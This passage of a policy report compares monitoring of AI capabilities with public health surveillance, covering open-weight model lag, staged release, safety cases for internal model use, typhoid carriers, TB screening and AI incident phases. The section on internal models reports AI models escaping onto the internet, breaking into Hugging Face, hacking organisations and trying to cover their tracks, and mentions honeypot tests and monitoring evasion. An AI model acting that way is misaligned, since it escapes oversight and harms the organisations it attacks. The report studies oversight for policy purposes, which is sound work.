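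The low price of open models also lets attackers make more attempts. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. The extra runs may not make up for DeepSeek's model being less capable, but a test that allows five or ten attempts will understate what a user can achieve with many more.

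A developer can retest a hosted model when someone invents a better tool, and restrict the model if the result is worrying. With open weights, the developer decides only once whether to release them, so the safety margin has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. It would be sensible to set a lower capability threshold for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service, though no one can say with confidence how much lower.

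Existing tests don't meet this standard. AISI says its comparison probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually describe the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one. Estimates of this lag vary because researchers measure different skills and count from different dates.

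*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap, based on an index that combines results from several cyber tests into one score. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

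In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that open-weight models were about three months behind in general ability on 3 December. The comparison used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models of different dates on a common scale. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

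The size of a lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. The three-month figure therefore doesn't mean that open models are catching up twice as fast outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind when they came out on 4 November. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3 was probably about five months behind in cybersecurity when Z.ai released its weights in late August.

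A lag of five months also fits results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while the cyber skills of downloadable models had improved.

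All these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers had trained on the public questions. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But hospitals and power companies don't benefit from a head start that exists only inside a laboratory.

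### What defenders can do in the meantime

The lag helps defenders only if they get the capability first and finish their repairs before an open model can do the same thing. In the invented case of the water plants, it took 95 days from the coordinator's first alert to make most plants safe. If the lag were 150 days, defenders would have to raise the alert within the first 55 days to finish in time. If it were 93 days, they would be too late even if they raised the alert on the first day.

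Publishing a security fix can also create a new danger. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update that contains it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A software maker can reduce this risk by shipping updates sooner after the fix becomes public.

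Hardening of this kind works no matter who releases the next model. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. The security newsletter Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted this as an admission that governments could no longer keep offensive AI capabilities from attackers.

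Defenders have fewer options in biology. Adler argued in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (May 2025) that a dangerous ability in one company's model is a warning that others will have it within months. Anthropic had by then found that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 helping novices make biological weapons. SaferAI has since placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, so a downloadable model with the abilities that worried Anthropic in 2025 probably exists already.

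It is much less clear that this has made an attack more likely, since the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant uplift. The remaining barriers are mostly physical, such as laboratory skill, materials and the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Governments can strengthen these checks while the models are still improving.

### The case for publishing weights

Open models avoid some of the problems that restricted access creates. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose disease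 in cassava plants using a phone with no signal.

Those examples are good reasons not to restrict most open models. But a model that fits on a farmer's phone is far below a capability threshold, so the examples have little bearing on whether a company should publish a model with advanced hacking skills.

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, and not controlled by a few closed-model companies, according to Baptista and Chen's news story on the launch of GLM-5.3. This is a serious point, because those teams have had the most trouble getting trusted access, and a company under attack cannot wait two days for Anthropic to check its identity. Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to fight off the break-in by OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on American models hindered its defense.

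The same release also helps attackers, who need to find only one system that its owner hasn't repaired. Open release is easiest to justify when the public can use the capability to protect itself and recover from mistakes, which is often true in cybersecurity. Most people couldn't use detailed help with pathogens to protect themselves, so releasing a model that provides it is hardest to justify. Judging each model by its capabilities therefore makes more sense than having one policy for all open models. CFG proposes tiers of this kind, in which developers may open a model only as far as they have shown to be safe.

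One company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. In 2025, CFG contrasted Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and released with extra precautions, with an open DeepSeek model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking.

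### What American and Chinese rules cover

The American framework for testing models before release explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek it. A former White House adviser told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

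American officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. One would have let US companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to use the Entity List, which can cut off unlicensed American access. Both would mainly affect law-abiding American businesses, most of which use the models for ordinary work, while a criminal who already has a copy would ignore them.

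China may be better placed to act, because it has authority over the companies that publish the strongest open models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

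GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, so they would presumably be exempt from China's controls. A stronger successor might need a licence if it used one of the listed technologies, and Chinese officials could then examine it before anyone downloaded it. The ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. But a simplified licence might not require any test of what the model can do, and an attacker abroad could still use the hosted version.

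### Staged release and testing before publication

In a staged release, the developer offers a model as a hosted service or to a few partners before it publishes the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

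A staged release of twelve or fourteen days gives defenders too little time to repair much. After about six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A staged release also lets outside testers examine the model while the developer can still change its mind, but governments have mostly missed that chance so far. Results that arrive after the weights are public can warn defenders but cannot affect the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and AISI planned to test an earlier Kimi model only once its weights were public.

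A stage of perhaps 90 days would be much more useful if government testers received the weights in confidence, altered the model as an attacker would, and reported their findings before the developer published the weights. Legitimate users would wait three months for the weights of a model they could probably already rent. The developer would lose more, because a less careful rival could publish first. Adler therefore suggests a legal minimum testing period for leading models that would apply to every developer.

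A national law would still not cover developers in other countries, and a single release anywhere gives everyone the capability. Adler calls this "the adoption problem" and thinks the United States and China share an interest in solving it, since neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Testing before publication is worth requiring even without an agreement between them, because each developer it covers is one less source of dangerous weights, but other protections are also needed.

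### Models that only the developer uses

A model in internal use may be both the most capable one a company has and the least monitored. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Staff get the newest model first. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Few outsiders can test a model during this period. Staff may also use helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

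An internal model may also be given access to the company's own code, security systems and training runs, which no customer would get, so it could do more damage if it misbehaved. Automated AI research would increase this risk, because a model needs broad access to run experiments and may work faster than people can check. A company might then keep such a model to itself to avoid helping competitors, which would widen the gap between internal and public models.

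The state laws and the European Code of Practice already require some reporting on internal use, but developers decide most of the content. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for these reports. The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model is acceptably safe. It would cover the risk that the model acts harmfully on its own initiative and the risk that an employee misuses or steals it. For each risk, the developer would examine the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

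Evidence about a model's means includes how much of the company's programming it can do and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unwatched. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on whether monitoring works when someone tries to get past it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to fail first, because models keep improving.

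A report would be due in these circumstances:

- within 14 days, if a new internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released and the existing safety case no longer covers it
- within 14 days, if a serious and unexpected incident undermines the safety case
- every three months in any case, so that many small changes do not add up unnoticed

Developers would have to include the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. They would give the regulator details of their protections against dishonest staff in a confidential annex, since a thief could use those details as a guide.

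Such a report might have helped OpenAI in the summer. Under the proposal, after the first escape onto the internet on 26 May, OpenAI would probably have had to produce a new safety case by 9 June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Whoever prepared it would have had to put together the warning signs that OpenAI's leaders missed. That would have helped only if the team that saw those signs had told that person about them.

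The proposal requires a developer to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. This standard weakens as open models improve, because a company could justify giving its staff an increasingly dangerous model on the grounds that criminals can download a similar one. That argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but it should not excuse weak controls on a model that can alter the company's own training runs, because no public model has that access.

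### What researchers and employees said in autumn 2026

GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning criticised internal testing at a briefing on 29 September, which Fortune reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Chan said that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He thought that running them with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name a case. Manning said that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks. Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review the models' records were very unreliable.

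OpenAI had already acknowledged that it deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three organisations. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

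Testers have to remove a model's refusals to measure its skill, so switching off safeguards isn't reckless in itself. But they can keep the monitoring, and a model without refusals needs more of it, along with a test environment that has no route to the internet. The criticism is right on this point, and both companies' accounts support it.

By November, the concern had spread to the companies' own staff. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier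 models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Employees can see test results that outsiders cannot, so their fears should be taken seriously, although "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the research staff. Anthropic's answer is also correct. Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from buying access to it, but the model can still access the company's systems, and almost nobody outside can check on it. A decision not to release a model for safety reasons should therefore lead to more reporting and inspection, whereas most current rules tie the fullest disclosure to release.

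Inspection is far more practical for unreleased models than for open ones because only a handful of companies have frontier models, whereas Barnett argues that containing a catastrophically dangerous model after it exists would require governments to monitor even small clusters of chips. Inspectors can examine the systems a company shows them, but Barnett points out that they may be unable to verify that the company has deleted every copy of a model.

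Reports and inspections work best together, because a company may leave things it does not want to discuss out of its own report, and an inspector with no information may not know where to look. If OpenAI had filed a report on 9 June, a government evaluator working inside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, could have checked whether the route to the internet was closed before the tests continued.

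## How does public health find and restrict hazards that show no symptoms?

Health authorities learn of most infectious disease when sick people go to a doctor. This misses people who carry an infection without feeling ill and viruses stored in laboratory freezers. To find these hazards, authorities trace outbreaks back to their source, test selected groups of people, and make laboratories register what they hold.

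Failing to detect a carrier can be disastrous. *Invisible epidemics* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) gives the example of Haiti, where United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal arrived after the 2010 earthquake. One or more of them carried cholera without symptoms, and the epidemic that followed caused more than 500,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths.

### How a case reaches the national agency

A notifiable disease is one that doctors and laboratories must by law report to a health authority. In the United States, state law imposes this duty. *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, from the national agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the usual steps. A person feels ill and sees a doctor, who makes a diagnosis, often with a laboratory's help. The doctor, hospital or laboratory then sends the details to the local or state health department, which makes sure the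 patient gets treatment, offers tests to people who may have caught the disease, and looks for an outbreak.

The health department then removes the patient's identity and sends the case to CDC, a voluntary step that states typically take. The local department needs a name to find the patient's contacts, but CDC can spot an outbreak that crosses state lines without knowing patients' identities. Many hospitals and laboratories now send their reports automatically from electronic records.

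CDC maintains standard case definitions so that counts from the 57 state, territorial and local systems that report to it are comparable. A case definition lists the symptoms, test results and contacts that make someone a case. Many definitions sort cases into confirmed, probable and suspected, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. For example, a patient with symptoms and a positive laboratory test might count as confirmed, and a patient with the same symptoms who lived with a confirmed case might count as probable.

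With a broad case definition, officials detect an outbreak sooner but also count people with other illnesses. A definition that requires symptoms excludes every healthy carrier, however good the laboratory test is.

### Four ways of looking for disease

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive surveillance | The health department waits for doctors and laboratories to report | Misses people who never see a doctor, and cases that doctors do not recognise or report |
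| Active surveillance | Staff contact clinics, search records or go out and test people | Needs many staff, so it is hard to keep up for long |
| Sentinel surveillance | A few chosen clinics or laboratories report in detail | May miss an outbreak somewhere else |
| Wastewater surveillance | Laboratories test sewage for traces of a pathogen | Cannot identify the infected people |

Routine reporting is mostly passive and poor at finding carriers. *The typhoid Mary legacy* (Nisbet, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,297 cases of typhoid and the closely related paratyphoid fever in England and Wales between 2004 and 2023. It found 224 people (2.7%) who still carried the bacteria after three weeks, and only nine who carried them for more than a year. Other studies put long-term carriage at 2% to 5% of cases, which would mean at least 160 people in this group. The difference may be partly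 because the British system detects a carrier only when somebody sends in another sample. Nisbet and colleagues recommend testing patients again after they finish their antibiotics.

Sewage testing can detect an infection in people who have no reason to see a doctor. Most people who catch polio never develop symptoms, but they shed the virus in their stools. In 2013, Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage. The government began a mass vaccination of children, and nobody became paralysed.

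These methods work best when officials already know which disease they are looking for. Event-based surveillance instead collects reports of anything unusual, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths in a village. During a 2023 outbreak of Marburg virus, Tanzania strengthened the desk that handles such reports, according to *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*.

### The case of Mary Mallon

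In the summer of 1906, six of the eleven people in a rented house at Oyster Bay, New York, caught typhoid fever, which spreads through contaminated food and water. The owner hired George Soper, a sanitary engineer, to find the source. In *Typhoid Mary*, Soper (1919) describes ruling out the water, the milk and the local clams before learning that the family had changed cooks about three weeks before the first person fell ill. The new cook, Mary Mallon, seemed healthy and had since left.

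An employment agency helped Soper trace part of Mallon's work history over the previous ten years. Typhoid had broken out in seven of the eight families he could identify, with 26 cases in all. Cooking kills the bacteria, but at Oyster Bay Mallon had served ice cream with cut-up raw peaches.

This was strong circumstantial evidence, but it had gaps. Soper could not account for about two of Mallon's previous five years, and earlier investigators had blamed the outbreaks on other causes. Mallon had also worked for one family for three years before anyone there became ill. She denied carrying the disease and refused to give samples. After a 1902 outbreak in Maine, her employer had rewarded her with money for helping the sick.

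In March 1907, health officials and five police officers took Mallon to hospital by force. Laboratory staff found typhoid bacteria in her stools on almost every day of the first two weeks, but later results varied. In July she had five negative tests in a row and then a positive one, and in August every test was negative. The bacteria returned in September, disappeared for about a month and came back in October. A doctor who tested her only in August, however often, would have declared her safe.

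The city confined Mallon on an island in the East River. It used a power to remove anyone "sick with any contagious, pestilential or infectious disease", according to Origins' *Who Was Typhoid Mary?*, although she had never felt sick. Her lawyers argued that she had committed no crime, had received no hearing and was in effect serving a life sentence. *The Budapest Congress* (1909), a medical journal's news column, reported that in July 1909 Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy but refused to release her because the court had to protect the community.

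A new health commissioner released Mallon in 1910 after she promised never to work as a cook again and to report regularly. Origins says she struggled to find other work, and officials lost track of her. In early 1915, typhoid infected 25 people at a New York maternity hospital and killed two of them. Mallon was working there as a cook under the name "Mrs. Brown". Officials sent her back to the island, where she lived until her death in 1938. Soper attributed 51 cases to her and thought the true number was probably much larger.

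The evidence against Mallon in 1907 was good, but it was a better reason to keep her out of kitchens than to confine her on an island. The city didn't try the milder restriction until 1910, and then did little to make it work. Mallon had to give up well-paid work as a skilled cook, and nobody checked closely on what she did next. She still bears much of the blame for the hospital outbreak, since by then she knew what officials believed about her and had broken a specific promise. This fits Jamrozik and Selgelid's plausible principle that a person's duty to avoid infecting others grows with the chance that they are infected, the harm that could result, and how much they know about both.

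The city also treated other carriers more gently than Mallon. At least three men with families kept returning to food work and were never forcibly confined, although some of them had infected more people than she had. As health departments found more healthy carriers, they realised they could not lock them all up, so they concentrated on those who handled food and relied mostly on persuasion and periodic visits.

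Most big American cities today keep a register of typhoid carriers, who live and work in the community but may not handle food or look after children, according to LSU Law's *Carrier State*. A carrier may still work as a restaurant's accountant, because the restriction applies only to activities that spread the disease.

Investigators also have better evidence than Soper did. *Locally acquired typhoid fever outbreak linked to chronic carriage in Ottawa, Canada* describes seven people who caught typhoid in the city between 2018 and 2022. None reported recent foreign travel. Genome sequencing linked cases years apart, and interviews with patients and their contacts led investigators to a carrier without symptoms. Six patients needed hospital care, and all seven recovered.

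### Whom to test for latent tuberculosis

A person with latent tuberculosis (TB) has an immune reaction to the bacteria but no sign of disease. About a quarter of the world's population, or 2 billion people, have latent TB, according to *Factors associated with pulmonary tuberculosis in LTBI individuals screened from close contacts*. Unlike Mallon, they cannot infect anyone, so there is no reason to restrict what they do. But some will later develop active TB, which can kill them and spread to others.

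*Recent advances in tuberculosis treatment* reports that only 5% to 10% of people infected with tuberculosis ever develop the disease. About half of those cases appear within two years of infection, and after that the risk becomes very small. For people with long-standing infections, *Global, regional, and national burden of HIV-negative tuberculosis, 1990–2021* gives an annual rate of 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. *The Management of Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant in People with HIV* reports that preventive treatment cuts the risk by 60% to 90%, but the treatment takes months, and the standard drug, isoniazid, can damage the liver.

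By these figures, testing and treating people infected recently prevents far more illness than doing the same for people infected long ago. Of 1,000 people with recent infections, about 25 to 50 would become ill within two years, and treatment would prevent 15 to 45 of those cases. Of 1,000 people infected long ago, fewer than one would become ill in the same period. If treated, almost all of them would risk liver damage from the drugs without benefiting.

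Testing everyone would be even more wasteful. In a city of a million people where 5% have long-standing TB infections, staff would have to test everyone to find the 50,000 who are infected. Only five to ten of those would develop TB in a given year, and treating all 50,000 would prevent three to nine cases a year. If the test also gave a false positive for 2% of uninfected people, another 19,000 would get a worrying result and perhaps months of unnecessary treatment.

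Health agencies therefore recommend testing for latent TB in people who are more likely to become ill, including people who live with a TB patient, people with HIV, and patients about to start drugs that suppress the immune system. The World Health Organization (WHO) follows the principle that the benefit to the person should outweigh the risk.

Some researchers think even this goes too far. Behr and colleagues argue that most people who test positive have already cleared the infection, and that more than 90% of people in the high-risk groups never develop TB. *Rethinking latent TB?*, a reply to them, points out that nobody has proposed treating everyone who tests positive. It adds that even a 1% rate in a high-risk group equals 1,000 cases per 100,000 people, which is extremely high for TB. The reply is persuasive about people with HIV, because those who test positive are 11 times as likely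 to develop TB as those who don't. But if Behr and colleagues are right that most infections clear, the figure of 2 billion includes many people who no longer carry live bacteria.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may possess any of the listed pathogens and toxins, which include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The requirement depends only on possession, so it applies even if nobody has fallen ill and the laboratory has never had an accident.

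The application lists the pathogens, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. Laboratories usually have to renew their registration every three years, and they need permission each time they transfer a listed pathogen.

At the end of 2024, the programme had registered 230 organisations and approved 8,902 people. It carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people from access. The FBI checks whether people fall into certain legal categories, such as being in the country unlawfully, so its check cannot detect a qualified scientist who has begun to plan an attack. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist who worked with anthrax at a government laboratory.

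Registered laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. A release includes any event that exposes a worker, even if nothing leaves the building. None of the 273 caused an illness, and the large number of harmless reports suggests that laboratories do report small failures. The programme also says that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness among the public.

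Ordinary hospital laboratories sometimes find a listed pathogen in a patient's sample without looking for it. They don't need to have registered beforehand, but they must notify the programme and say what they did with the sample. The programme received 1,484 such notices in 2024.

Public health controls are weakest for material that nobody knows about. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, one of the most tightly controlled pathogens in the world. CDC has since proposed a separate form for reporting such discoveries, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*.

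Registration can also be slow. Two applications from 2019 were still pending at the start of 2024. The programme approved one that year, and the other applicant withdrew. Inspection reports are faster. In 2025, the programme issued 88% of its final reports within its target of 30 working days.

### When a country must tell the world

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among 196 countries, including every member of WHO at the time the latest amendments took effect. They require governments to report events that could threaten other countries. A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new subtype of human influenza, are always reportable. For other events, Annex 2 of the regulations asks four questions:

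- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government that answers yes to any two of these questions must notify WHO. Suppose six people in a border town develop severe pneumonia and the laboratory cannot identify the cause. The event is serious and unexpected, so the government has to report it, even though nobody yet knows whether the disease can spread from person to person.

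According to CDC, a country has 48 hours to assess an event after learning of it, and 24 hours to notify WHO once it concludes that the event may be an international emergency. WHO then decides whether the event is one.

Amendments to the regulations, which the United States rejected in July 2025, took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) explains that they create a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to spread widely and overwhelm health systems. Each country must also name a national authority to oversee the regulations. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that the amendments give WHO no new powers. WHO can declare the new kind of emergency, but it still cannot order a government to close a school or a border,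 or fine one that stays silent.

### How well the reporting works

Countries reported 8.3 million cases of tuberculosis (TB) in 2024, or 78% of the estimated total, according to EMJ's *Global TB Fight Stalls Despite Modest Decline in Cases*. Doctors either did not diagnose or did not report the other cases, which number more than 2 million. Surveys that test whole communities also keep finding people who have TB bacteria in their samples but no symptoms.

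Speed is easier to measure. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it starts, one more day to notify the responsible authority, and another seven days to complete seven early steps, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

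| | Met the target | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (7 days) | 54% | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notification (1 day) | 71% | 0 days | 24 days |
| Early response (7 days) | 49% | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | 27% | | |

The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Countries did best with viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, meeting the whole target in 6 of 11 outbreaks. They met it in none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, perhaps because doctors are quicker to report a patient who is bleeding than a child with a rash.

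*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports a better result for Thailand, which recorded 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. Half of the 827 events with complete data met the whole target. This result isn't directly comparable with that of the five countries, because officials there chose which events to study, while Thailand included many more routine ones.

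Both sets of figures probably make the systems they describe look better than they are, because they exclude outbreaks that nobody noticed. For a disease new to an area, they also measure delay from when the first known patient developed symptoms, which leaves out any earlier spread among people who felt well.

### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain behind the regulations. Countries report outbreaks early, and in return other countries limit the damage they do to travel and trade. The bargain failed in 2020, when many people suspected China of playing down the first COVID-19 outbreak and 96 countries had imposed border measures by 3 April.

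In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a variant of the COVID-19 virus with an alarming number of mutations and quickly shared its genetic sequence. The review *COVID-19* dates the first confirmed sample to 9 November and South Africa's report to WHO to 24 November. WHO's advisers met two days later, and the variant became known as Omicron.

Britain was the first country to ban flights from the region, and others soon followed. The United States announced restrictions on 26 November, too late to keep the variant out. The first American case was a traveller who had returned to California from South Africa on 22 November, two days before the report to WHO, according to *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant*. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there, according to *Omicron*, an article on the discovery.

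The bans may have slowed the variant by a few days, which could have helped some hospitals prepare. They also did severe economic damage in southern Africa, especially to tourism, according to *The End of the Beginning?*. Patients there were often among the last to get the vaccines that companies developed from the shared data. Critics warned at the time that the bans would lead other countries to conceal new variants. It is hard to tell whether any have, because there are no reports of concealed variants to count.

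The fourth question in Annex 2 makes this problem worse by treating a significant risk of travel restrictions as a reason to notify WHO. Governments must therefore report in the cases where they have most to lose by doing so. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) called for global health law to reflect the evidence on such bans. The regulations already require countries that significantly restrict travel to give WHO their health reasons, but set no penalty for a bad reason.

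Compensation is another possible remedy. Jamrozik and Selgelid ask when health authorities should compensate carriers for the burdens placed on them. A city could have paid Mallon not to work as a cook for much less than it cost to keep her on an island for 26 years. The amended regulations provide for fairer access to vaccines and tests in an emergency, but they would not compensate South Africa for the tourism it lost.

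## Does the comparison with public health surveillance hold?

The comparison holds better for screening healthy people and registering laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens than for counting cases. Researchers have mostly borrowed case-counting methods from epidemiology, but these methods cannot detect a capability that nobody has misused. Screening and registration are closer to what a government needs for latent capabilities, though AI models differ from patients and pathogens in ways that affect which rules would work.

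### Counting AI incidents like cases of disease

Public databases of AI incidents consist mainly of news stories. When the number of stories rises, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. Health agencies face a similar problem in an epidemic, because case counts depend on how many people get tested. They often describe an outbreak by its phase instead of relying on exact figures. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, define six phases for a type of AI incident:

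1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
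6. Rare, mitigated: controls work well, though some risk remains.

A type of incident can also move backwards, for example when a safeguard stops working.

The researchers tried this on self-driving cars because California has unusually good data on them. Companies that test them there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. For comparison, a public database of news reports listed 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 reports. The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days.

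The researchers then assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the news database and once from the mandatory crash reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}\approx 0.062$$

The news database missed most of the collisions. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the official record had at least one collision in every month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and it reached only 0.20 when the researchers shifted one series by two months, so reporting delays do not explain the mismatch.

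Almost any method of sorting months into six phases would fail with data this sparse, so the result does not show that phases are useless. But serious misuse of a frontier model should be much rarer than a minor car crash, so the data on it will be even sparser.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the technology should read the data and declare the phase. Using only the news reports, the researchers picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This is fairly weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers read the reports themselves instead of using an independent panel, and they had already analysed the official record. They also acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. In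 a later abstract, they describe the framework as a way to structure expert judgement, not replace it.

Their other case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Nobody keeps an official count of these, so the researchers used 296 incidents from the news database. They adjusted for use, estimated from the popularity of eight open-source tools on the software site GitHub, and for media attention, estimated from Google searches. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for all 43 months to the end of the data. This pattern held under many changes to the assumptions. The six-phase rules classified the period as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because they knew of nothing that had reduced the risk in a lasting way.

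The two cases also differed in what anyone could do about them. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving cars at once. Nobody could do the same with deepfake tools, because users had already copied them thousands of times. A new TikTok policy in 2020 did seem to help, but it relied on the company's control of its platform. A developer can likewise suspend a hosted AI model, but not an open-weight model that users have already copied.

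### Separating harm from use

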